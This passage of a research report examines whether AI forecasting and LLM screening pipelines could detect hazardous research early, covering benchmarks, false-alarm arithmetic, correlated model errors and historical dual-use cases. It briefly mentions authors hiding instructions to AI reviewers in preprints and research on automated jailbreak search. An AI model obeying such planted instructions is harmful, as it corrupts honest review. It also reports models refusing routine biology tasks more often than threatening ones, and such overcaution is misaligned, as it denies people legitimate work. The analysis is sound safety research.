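| CUSP | 4,760 advances, 17,429 questions | GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS, Llama 3.3 | 45–53% right on whether an advance would happen |
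| ForeSci | 500 tasks in four areas of AI | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.6 | Research agents slightly better than plain models at matching later developments |
| IdeaForecastBench | 624 forecasts across 52 topics | GPT-4.1, two Qwen2.5 models, Qwen3.5-9B | At least one of five ideas matched a later paper in 53–95% of cases, using each model's best method |

Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, so the scores may understate what AI can do now. The problems with the tests will stay relevant for longer than the scores.

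### Trends, combinations and hints

PreScience comes closest to testing whether anyone can predict which topics will take off. One of its tasks is to predict how much each of 202 AI topics' share of papers will change from one year to the next. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple statistical methods on this task, not language models. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the true average change for every topic.

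The best method for single topics, which favoured those with highly cited authors, had an R² of only 0.17. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line gave 0.15. A method that favoured highly cited topics had the strongest correlation with actual outcomes, at 0.61, but an R² of −2.37. It put topics in roughly the right order, but its predictions of the size of the changes were badly wrong. The order matters more for triage, so this method could still be useful.

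In another task, closer to the sound-location problem, a system is given a paper and has to guess which earlier papers later authors will cite alongside it as major influences. The best system, an AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing ranking strategies, had an R-precision of 0.19. If later authors cited ten earlier papers in this way, about two of them would be in the system's top ten. That is impressive, given how many papers it had to choose from. But looking for papers similar to the given paper's references did almost as well (0.16), and similarity wouldn't help much in connecting work on birdsong with work on hearing aids.

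Language models did better at writing the title and abstract of a future paper, but they received the real paper's main references, which are a large hint. GPT-5 scored 5.64 out of 10 for similarity to the real abstract, and a version that could search the earlier literature scored 5.86. Copying one of the references unchanged would have scored 4.31.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, show how much such hints help. They asked small models for research proposals and measured how well these matched later papers. One model scored 62.6 when given only a research question from a real future paper, and 51.3 when given only the earlier papers that had inspired that paper. With both, it scored 63.0, and special training raised this to 69.7. The question therefore helped more than the earlier literature, but a horizon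 scanner doesn't know the question in advance.

Ajith and colleagues also had their system write a year's worth of imaginary AI papers, adding each to the literature that later ones could draw on. The imaginary papers were less varied than real ones and grew more alike as the year went on. Someone who asks a language model for a hundred future hazards could likewise get many versions of a few ideas.

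### Will it happen, and when?

For CUSP, Wu and colleagues turned published advances into questions about whether each would happen, by what method and when. In one case, researchers had found compounds that strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025. It then answered yes to a false, altered version of the claim.

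The models were good at choosing a method from a list. GPT-5.4 got 79% right, against 25% for guessing. The six models did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen at all, scoring between 45% and 53%. Wu and colleagues add that always answering "no" would have scored 57%. That comparison may be unfair, because the models' scores combine each question with its negated form, and always answering "no" to both would get exactly half right.

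GPT-5.4 did just as badly on advances from before its training data ended (50%) as on later ones (49%). If foresight were the only difficulty, it should have done much better on the earlier advances, so these scores alone don't show that language models lack foresight. The questions seem to depend on fine details that a model may not retain even if the paper was in its training data. They also test whether a model can tell a true finding from a nearly identical false one, which is a different skill from noticing that a whole field is about to grow.

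The models usually predicted dates that were too late, by a median of four months for Llama 3.3 and 26 months for GPT-4o. Some of this error arises because Wu and colleagues chose only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for later dates would look too pessimistic. But the models were also late on at least one question whose answer nobody knew at the time. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, was 79.6%. A new model passed 83% in May, sooner than any of the tested models had predicted. A scanner who relied on such dates would overestimate their lead time.

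When people and GPT-4o received the same evidence about 100 AI advances, people got 73% of the yes/no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. However, the people took the test after many of the events had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but they had still lived through the period, while GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models on most of the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how people compare with the best AI systems.

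### Vague and persuasive forecasts

IdeaForecastBench reports the highest scores, but they are also the easiest to misread. Li and colleagues gave each model the recent literature on a topic, such as reinforcement learning or medical imaging, and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue in roughly the next four months. Another model then judged whether any later paper matched any of the ideas. With a short summary of the literature, Qwen2.5-14B had at least one match 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1, which is usually considered much more capable.

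The Qwen model's forecasts were vaguer than GPT-4.1's, averaging 6.5 compared with 3.6 on a scale from 0 (a precise idea) to 12 (a very general one). Across all the models in that comparison, the vaguest forecasts matched a later paper about 41% of the time and the most precise about 21%. Li and colleagues can't say how much of the Qwen model's lead came from vagueness. Even people found the matching hard, and in an earlier version of the study, eight annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

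In one example from that earlier version, a model predicted an automated search for multi-step "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a language model's safeguards. A hazard scanner might want to follow such research. The judge matched the prediction with a paper posted in the same month as the forecast. Work on the paper must have started well before then, so the model had identified a project that was already under way. This could still be useful, but the lead time was a few weeks at most.

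ForeSci required specific forecasts, such as which of several research directions would gain momentum over the next three or six months. Tian and colleagues compared plain language models with research agents that could search a collection of earlier papers. Averaged across the four models, using agents raised the match with later developments from 0.62 to about 0.64, and raised a measure of how persuasive reviewers would find the answers from 0.60 to 0.65. In one case, an agent supported its plan well with earlier papers but ranked last a problem that the answer key ranked first. People doing horizon scanning should therefore not assume that a well-referenced forecast is accurate.

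### How the future leaks into a test

All these tests use past periods whose outcomes the researchers already know, and that knowledge can reach the forecaster in several ways, most obviously through a language model's training data. Developers announce when the data end, but outsiders usually can't check. Tian and colleagues searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 for names that should have been unknown at the time. They found 117 suspicious mentions and judged that none came from later knowledge. This is reassuring, although a model could use later knowledge without naming anything.

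Web search can leak far more information from after a model's cutoff. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search only pages from before its cutoff, its score for dates rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrestricted search raised it by another 0.44. Even one misdated web page could therefore make a poor forecaster look good.

Someone who writes a question in 2026 about the research of 2025 already knows which problems turned out to be interesting, so asking about one of them gives a clue. Tian and colleagues limited this problem by choosing tasks that a reader could have worked out from evidence available at the time. That makes the test fairer but removes real surprises, which a horizon scanner most wants to catch.

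Citation maps have a similar problem. To place papers from 2010 in the newer map, Klavans and colleagues used 69 million references in those papers and 39 million citations from later ones. They estimate that later citations move less than 1% of papers to a different cluster each year, so the effect is probably modest.

The most reliable solution is to record forecasts before the outcome exists and then wait for it. Wu and colleagues have begun to collect questions for such forecasts.

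### Why AI forecasters do well elsewhere

AI systems do much better on other forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that it was about 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records.

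These results don't necessarily contradict CUSP. Metaculus questions are typically about things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and forecasters can look up past figures and recent news. They can look up much less about a particular finding in mice. The Metaculus outcomes also lay in the future, so hindsight couldn't help anyone. The bots were also newer and built for forecasting.

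The Metaculus results suggest that once somebody has named a research direction, an AI forecaster may be as good as a professional at judging whether, say, free software for locating voice recordings will exist by June 2028. The AI could repeat the estimate every week for thousands of directions at little cost. However, neither test shows that AI can write the right questions.

### Growth is not hazard

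Even a perfect growth forecast would do little to narrow the search for dangerous AI research, because so much of the field is growing. Rahkovsky and colleagues identified 600 large clusters of AI research in 2020 and predicted exceptional growth for 161 of them, more than a quarter. Their leading candidates included soft robotics, hate-speech detection and fairness in machine learning. The list also included "text completion", two years before ChatGPT made the technology famous. The forecast deserves some credit for this, but it did not distinguish text completion from soft robotics as a possible source of harm.

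A slow-growing topic can still be hazardous. A hazardous method could stay in a small cluster because few people can afford to work on it, or because companies stop publishing about it once it becomes valuable. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Science says that the map leaves out unpublished work and covers Chinese-language research incompletely. Growth forecasts are probably most useful after an expert has judged a direction hazardous, because they can then help estimate how soon it might spread.

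### Citations arrive late

A citation map can't show a topic until researchers have written papers about it, others have cited them, and a database has recorded the papers and citations. Klavans and colleagues' top AI forecast in 2018 was for generative adversarial networks, a technique that can produce realistic fake faces. Researchers had already published 964 papers on it that year, so the topic was easy to notice without software.

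CSET's current map has a longer delay. According to ETO's *Documentation*, CSET last defined the research clusters in summer 2025, using only papers at least 1,000 days old. The cluster boundaries therefore reflect research published before about the end of 2022. Newer papers go into existing clusters, and a new direction can't get its own cluster until CSET redraws the map, and then only if it has at least 50 papers.

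Under those rules, the noise-pollution preprint from the sound-location story would be too new to help define a cluster until month 33. By then the free program would have been available for 11 months. A scanner who wanted to give a warning before the program's release in month 22 would have to read the individual papers rather than rely on clusters.

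## Can software find the few hazardous papers among tens of thousands?

Citation maps are too slow to give an early warning and there are too few experts to read everything, so software would have to do most of the reading. In *Ten simple rules to consider regarding preprint submission*, Bourne, Polka and colleagues (2017) encouraged researchers to build tools that automatically flag ethical, legal and social problems in preprints. Language models have since made it very cheap to read a paper. But hazardous papers are probably so rare that even an accurate filter would flag far more harmless papers than hazardous ones, and nobody has an agreed set of hazardous papers with which to train or test one.

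### A pipeline in five stages

A triage pipeline starts with daily intake. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, about 1,360 a day, and collecting them takes few resources. The main choice is which subject categories to include. Taking only the AI categories would save work but might well exclude the hearing-aid paper in the sound-location story. Intake also misses unpublished work and code released without a paper.

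The next step is a cheap filter on titles and abstracts. In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) paid about 0.4 cents per record to screen abstracts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models they tested. Screening a month of arXiv papers this way would cost about $170 and take 15 minutes. The filter misses papers whose abstracts don't mention the dangerous part, which may be a detail of the method or a file in the supplement.

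A language model then reads the full text of each remaining paper and scores it against a written rubric. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI systems rate 150 conference submissions, at an average cost of 5.8 cents per review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough system that assessed correctness, significance and other qualities in separate steps, ran code and searched the web. It reviewed 22,977 papers for AAAI, a large AI conference, in less than a day for under $1 each. Reading all of arXiv in full would therefore cost between about $2,400 and $42,000 a month. At the lower price, a scanner could afford to skip the abstract filter and avoid losing the hazardous papers that the filter wrongly discards.

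Software that reads papers cheaply may not judge them well, though. Participants in the AAAI trial rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors. But about half of the reviewers and organisers who responded said the AI had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and some participants commented that it struggled to tell which problems mattered most, a judgement that makes up most of a hazard scanner's job.

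Software then groups flagged papers with similar text or references, so that experts can consider a research direction rather than individual papers. Grouping also takes few resources but, like a citation map, it can separate related papers that come from different fields.

Experts review the groups last. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, tried out these final two stages with CSET's Map of Science. They narrowed the map to 17 clusters of AI research relevant to the US Department of Defense and sent them to six experts a week before a discussion. They guessed that people could review at most 20 clusters. A cluster on image forgery surprised the experts, who thought it could matter for national security, but they learned nothing from one on deep neural networks because it was so general. They also noticed that the list omitted large language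 models, two years after the release of ChatGPT. So experts can catch some of what the software missed, but only if they already know about it.

Expert time is the scarcest resource. If judging a flagged paper takes an hour, 1,000 flags would occupy about six people full time for a month. The earlier stages have to limit the number of flags without discarding the few hazardous papers.

### How well models screen for relevance

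Language models are good at deciding whether a paper is about a given subject. Li and colleagues tested 11 of them on three topics in materials science: machine learning for concrete, simulations of water and ions in tiny pores, and lithium extraction with one family of materials. Specialists labelled between 200 and 440 papers per topic as relevant or irrelevant. The models received only each paper's title and abstract, along with the specialists' criteria.

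The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of relevant papers a model classifies correctly (its recall) and the share of irrelevant papers it classifies correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5. Seven models scored above 0.90 on all three topics, and the best scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Screening 10,000 records takes under four minutes, while a person reading two abstracts a minute would need about 83 hours.

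In another test, Li and colleagues looked for papers containing density measurements for certain kinds of glass. Abstracts often leave these out, and they are usually in a table in the text. A model screened about 15,000 abstracts and then read the full text of the promising papers. It identified 205 papers with usable data, whereas an earlier search by hand had found 48 from the same publisher. The 205 is the model's own count, so it may include mistakes, but the result suggests that reading the full text can find important details missing from abstracts.

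Results elsewhere are good but less impressive. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, language models found 86.6% of the relevant medical papers, about the same as human screeners, but raised more false alarms. CSET has built classifiers that pick out three technology topics from more than 260 million publications. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, report these results:

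| Topic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Development of large language models | 88% | 100% |
| Chip design and fabrication | 86% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity | 80% | 75% |

A scanner could use such classifiers to send papers to the right expert. Using the cybersecurity classifier as a first filter would be risky, because it would discard a quarter of the cybersecurity papers before anyone assessed their danger.

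All of these tests measured relevance to a subject, not hazard. Two chemists using the same written criteria would nearly always agree on whether a paper concerns lithium extraction, usually from the abstract alone. But whether a paper would make serious harm markedly easier depends on what other tools exist, who might use them and what somebody may invent next year. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) hints at how much harder such judgements are. From titles and abstracts, several models could separate articles that experts had recommended from ones they hadn't, but they did much worse at distinguishing several levels of quality.

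### When one paper in 10,000 is hazardous

Suppose that a hazard filter worked as well as the best relevance filters, correctly classifying 97% of both hazardous and harmless papers, and that one paper in 10,000 is hazardous. The second figure is a guess, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Of October's 42,152 papers, about 4 would be hazardous and the filter would flag nearly all of them. It would also flag 3% of the harmless ones:

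42,148 × 0.03 ≈ 1,264 false alarms.

About 4 of the 1,268 flagged papers are hazardous, a precision of 0.3%. At an hour per paper, eight people would need the whole month to review them all.

If a second filter had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would wrongly flag about 38 (3%) of the 1,264 false alarms and keep almost all of the true cases. Precision would rise to about 9%, and one person could check every flag in just over a week.

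Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to how a filter would perform here. A filter with 94.1% recall that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless papers has a balanced accuracy of 0.97, and so does one with 99.9% recall that wrongly flags 5.9%. On a month of arXiv papers, the first would raise about 42 false alarms and the second about 2,490.

The tests are also too small to show whether a filter reaches such a low rate of false alarms. Even if a model made no mistakes on 400 irrelevant papers, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, which would mean over 300 false alarms a month. Testing a hazard filter would require tens of thousands of ordinary papers. The test would be cheap to run, though experts would have to check the papers the filter flagged.

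Low base rates make papers hard to identify even in ordinary peer review, where accepted papers are far more common than hazardous ones are in the wider literature. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared several ways of using language models to predict which papers a leading machine-learning conference would accept. Only one method was more accurate than predicting that every paper would be rejected, and the difference was 0.3 percentage points.

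### Why a second model helps less than it should

The optimistic figure of 38 false alarms depends on the models making independent errors. Similar models are unlikely to do so because they learn from much of the same text. If the phrase "automated attack" misleads one model into flagging a harmless paper on board games, it may well mislead the next.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The number of independent votes that a panel is really worth is

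*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine models were wrong, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

If the same correlation *φ* applies to the two filters, and each wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless papers, the chance that the second repeats a false alarm made by the first is *p* + *φ*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 3% and *φ* at 0.39, that chance is 41%, compared with 3% if their errors were independent. About 516 false alarms would survive the second filter instead of 38, and precision would be 0.8%.

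The table shows how precision changes with the base rate. Each filter is right 97% of the time on both kinds of paper.

| Base rate | Hazardous papers a month | One filter | Two filters, independent errors | Two filters, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 422 | 25% | 91% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 42 | 3% | 51% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.3% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.03% | 1% | 0.08% |

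The top row is close to the share of bioRxiv preprints that Sharma and colleagues' pipeline would flag, rightly or wrongly. In the bottom row, more than two months would typically pass before one true case appeared.

Kohli's correlation may not apply exactly to the imaginary filters, which are wrong 3% of the time, because the models in that study were wrong about a third of the time. But other studies also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a design much like this pipeline on essays, chatbot replies and other short texts. A cheap "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, scored each text against a rubric and passed uncertain cases to a more expensive language model. When one decision model was confidently wrong, language models gave the same answer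 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. The two-step design saved money but was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. For 98% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but voting could not identify which one.

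Better models may not help with this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Giving the second filter different information would probably help more. For example, the first filter could read the abstract, and the second could read the released code or check whether the paper removes an obstacle listed in a bottleneck table.

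### Who decides the right answer?

People who build other kinds of paper filter usually have a list of confirmed cases. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise the output of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, using 2,202 papers that journals had already retracted for this reason. There is no equivalent list of hazardous papers, since journals rarely retract a sound paper for being dangerous.

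The nearest substitutes have serious gaps. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 542 prompts that experts compiled in three groups according to biological risk, but these are things a user might ask an AI system, not research papers. Machine-learning conferences let reviewers raise ethics flags on papers, but *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed flagged papers that were resubmitted after rejection and found that a concern may not resurface because the new reviewers happen not to raise it. An unflagged paper is therefore not a reliable example of a harmless one.

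Specialists also disagree about what the labels should be. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) surveyed research on the security of language technology and found wide disagreement about which harms such work can cause. A model trained on one group's labels would learn that group's opinions, so it might flag AI research that a model trained on another group's labels would not.

### Model judges of hazard

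Without agreed labels, developers of a scanner can at least check whether a model's scores are consistent. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each of their 1,000 biology preprints three times, changing the order of the criteria each time. Agreement between the scores, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria. Only eight criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. The least consistent criterion concerned how to synthesise or obtain a dangerous agent, which is especially important for a hazard scanner.

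Changing the model made a bigger difference. On the same preprints and criteria, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16 out of 5 and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, gave 0.19. Sharma and colleagues flagged any paper that scored at least 3 on one criterion, so the number of flags must depend heavily on which model does the scoring. Ranking papers and sending a fixed number to experts would remove the effect of a difference in strictness.

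Ranking works only if the models put papers in a similar order, though. When Leysen and colleagues compared the six systems' quality ratings of the same conference papers, the correlation between any two systems' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Models seem to disagree about hazard too. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that three language models disagreed strongly when they assessed dual-use risk, though they disagreed least about harmfulness itself. The researchers concluded that credible assessment needs human judges.

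The findings that models often disagree and that they share many errors come from different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a hazard scanner could have both problems. Two models might disagree about dozens of borderline papers and still miss the same dangerous one because nothing in its vocabulary sounds alarming.

Several tests suggest that models rely on alarming vocabulary. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents routine biology tasks and threatening ones that experts had written to avoid obvious warning words. Models refused the routine tasks more often than the threatening ones. Models that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other, which suggests that surface wording triggered both. This benchmark measured refusals rather than assessments of papers, but *SciHazard* (2026) similarly argues that automated judges of scientific harm lack specialist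 knowledge and rely on superficial cues. Its scoring method, which looks up relevant information first, agreed with experts better than the other methods it tested. A hazard filter could likewise consult earlier papers and known bottlenecks before giving a score.

An AI system may also refuse to read the papers that a scanner most needs it to read. Google's safety filter blocked one of the systems in Leysen and colleagues' study from reviewing three of the 150 papers, apparently because of an image in each. Two other Google models reviewed all three. If the same share of arXiv papers (2%) were blocked, the scanner would have more than 800 unread papers a month.

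A model's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on how a scanner counts refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked language models to identify hazardous biological sequences among 844 records. One model gave a verdict on only 309 of them. Among those, it raised no false alarms but detected very few of the hazardous sequences. If every refusal counts as a flag, the model catches 83% of the hazardous sequences and wrongly flags 38% of the harmless ones. A pipeline should record refusals separately and send the refused papers to another model, then to a person if that model also fails.

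### Authors can change the score

Software that filters papers by their wording can miss hazardous ones, because many authors don't mention the danger. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. The potential for misuse is obvious in this field, but only 57% of the papers acknowledged it. A filter that looked for such acknowledgements would miss the other 43%, and would probably miss a larger share in a field where misuse is less obvious.

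A short statement can also change how a model rates an otherwise identical paper. Leysen and colleagues varied only the section where authors disclose their use of AI. All six systems gave lower average ratings when the disclosure was that AI had done all the work, but disclosing ordinary help with writing or code had no significant effect on any of them. In a simulated conference, disclosing that an AI agent had run the research also raised some systems' rejection rates by 8 to 18 percentage points among papers they would otherwise have accepted.

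A hazard filter could react similarly to a paragraph about ethics. A paper that carefully describes how its method could be misused might get a high hazard score, while a less careful paper on the same method goes unflagged. If researchers learned this, they would have a reason to leave the warning out. Some might even try to manipulate the filter, since Leysen and colleagues cite cases in which authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in their preprints.

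Scanners can reduce the effect by removing hidden text and scoring each paper with and without its ethics statement. If the two scores differ a lot, a person should look at the method. This wouldn't help when the whole paper uses reassuring language. For example, a paper on "monitoring wellbeing" might describe a method that also makes people easier to track.

### Hazards spread across several papers

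Every stage so far scores papers one at a time, so even a perfect scorer would clear all three papers in the sound-location story.

Comparing every paper with every other one is too expensive. October's 42,152 papers form about 888 million pairs, and checking them all would cost about $3.6 million if each pair cost as much as one abstract. There are more than 12 trillion groups of three. Comparing only papers from the same month would also miss the sound-location program, whose ingredients appeared months apart, so the scanner would need to compare new papers with old ones too.

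It would be more practical to have a model write two short entries for each paper, one on what it makes possible and one on what still prevents wider use. For the noise-pollution preprint, the entries might be "identifies the city in a street recording" and "fails when someone is speaking." The first entry for the hearing-aid paper would be "separates speech from background sound." Software could then look for papers that supply what others lack, even if they share no references. Li and colleagues have shown that models can extract roughly this sort of structured information from full texts, but matching needs with solutions across fields is a different task that would need its own test.

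Most matches would be harmless, because much of ordinary science progresses by combining methods. The pipeline would still need a rubric to select the few combinations worth an expert's time, and the base-rate problem would recur with many more candidates.

### Testing the pipeline on old papers

Checking a sample of the papers that the filter discarded is an impractical way to measure recall when hazardous papers are very rare. With four hazardous papers a month and 97% recall, the filter would miss about one every eight months, and experts would have to read some 320,000 discarded papers to expect to find it. A random sample of 500 papers with no misses, like the one Sharma and colleagues report, therefore provides almost no evidence about recall for very rare hazards.

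A trial on past literature avoids this problem by starting with known cases, as Murdick planned to do for the intelligence programme FUSE. People not involved in building the pipeline would list research directions that later proved hazardous, the earliest papers in each, and the date the harm became possible. They would also list directions that looked alarming at the time but came to nothing. The testers would mix papers from both groups with all the ordinary papers from the same months, then run the pipeline on them in date order, without access to later citations or web pages.

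Recall would be the share of hazardous directions for which the pipeline sent the experts at least one paper before harm became possible. Counting directions is fairer than counting papers, since one early flag may be enough. The testers should also record how long before that point the first flag came. They should count the ordinary papers flagged too, because a pipeline can reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

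As in tests of forecasting, a model's training data could reveal the answers. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) acknowledges this problem with its own test papers. The problem is worse for hazards because the training data may also include news reports about the harm. Using an older model would avoid this, but models available before about 2022 were probably too weak to apply a detailed rubric.

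If a model flags the true hazards but not false starts that looked just as worrying at the time, it is probably drawing on training data about what happened later. Testers could also remove names and dates, paraphrase the abstracts and see whether recall falls. The medical screening study had a cleaner design because it tested models only on reviews published after their training ended. A hazard trial could likewise include recent papers and use experts' judgements as the standard, but this would measure agreement with experts rather than actual harm.

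Another way to estimate recall is to have an expert panel search the same months without seeing the pipeline's results. If the panel finds ten hazardous papers and the pipeline finds six of those ten, its estimated recall is 60%. This estimate is likely to be too high, because the panel and the pipeline would both tend to find the easy cases. Replacing the panel with a second language model would make the bias worse. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that methods that infer accuracy from how often judges agree typically assume independent errors and fail when models share errors.

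Even a careful trial would leave a lot of uncertainty, because there may be few well-documented cases. If the pipeline caught 16 of 20 listed hazardous directions, its measured recall would be 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The testers could narrow this range by also running the pipeline on new papers, storing its flags with dated predictions, and grading them several years later.

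## Which hazardous directions were caught early, and which were missed?

Testing a scanning pipeline on old papers requires research directions whose outcomes are now known. The best-documented cases come from physics and biology, where specialists have argued about dangerous results since the 1930s. Machine learning has a shorter record, and several of its cases are still unresolved.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

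In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger within weeks because he had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. If each split atom released enough neutrons to split others, the energy could run a power station or destroy a city.

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. As early as 1935, Szilard had suggested that nuclear physicists in a few countries should share dangerous results only with one another. He feared that it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Collingridge described the same problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, 45 years later.

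When Szilard raised the idea of secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but to Fermi this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was doing similar work, and said he would cable if the Americans decided to hold back their results. No cable came for weeks, so in March Joliot's group published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends then tried to arrange a pact to withhold such results. British physicists, Niels Bohr and several American laboratories agreed, but in April Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to it, and needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. A news service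 had also wrongly reported that Americans had announced the same discovery.

The French group's next paper appeared on 22 April, 11 weeks after Szilard's letter. The paper helped prompt official nuclear research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

American physicists began keeping fission research secret in 1940. That June, two physicists at Berkeley published a result that was a step toward plutonium without seeing its connection with bombs, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had already begun asking journal editors to let a committee review papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement.

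Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, calls the arrangement very successful at preventing publication. One withheld American measurement may have mattered a great deal, because it would have shown German physicists that they were wrong to rule out carbon for a reactor. They never obtained enough heavy water, the rare alternative.

But withholding the papers also drew attention to the research. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin that other countries must be working on a bomb, according to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026). The withheld papers came out in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

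### Mousepox, 2001

Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse plagues altered mousepox, a virus that doesn't endanger people, and found that the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make a form of smallpox that vaccines couldn't stop.

Signs had been appearing in the literature for about five years. The journal that published the experiment had printed similar research in 1996 and 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. Two committees reviewed the proposal before the work began, and the researchers told them that a virus lethal to the mice was possible but unlikely. Ron Jackson, one of the researchers, recalls that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment.

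The team gave the first public warning, partly by accident. Jackson's colleague Ian Ramshaw mentioned the result in a *New Scientist* interview about something else, and the magazine ran a story in January 2001 to coincide with the paper. The researchers had already consulted the Australian government and two smallpox experts, none of whom objected to publication.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. That judgment is easier to make afterwards, but the earlier papers support it. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) points out that neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about smallpox, so the people who understood the virus were separated from those who understood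 the threat.

Some experts credit the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Three years later, the Fink committee's list of worrying experiments began with making a vaccine ineffective. Nobody is known to have used the method as a weapon. Alistair Ramsay, a member of the team, later told Physiology News that publicising the result would have been right even after the anthrax attacks of late 2001.

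### Transmissible bird flu, 2011–2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had made a version that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group had reached a similar result by a different method.

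Fouchier also gave the first prominent warning. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises it on research that could be misused, to review both papers. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals remove key details. In January, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board changed its position, voting unanimously for full publication of one revised paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of the other, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

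The board changed its vote partly because new information led it to think the viruses less dangerous than they first appeared, and partly for a practical reason. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that the board could find no workable way to get the missing details to the scientists who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. The second vote is therefore weak evidence that the first overestimated the danger.

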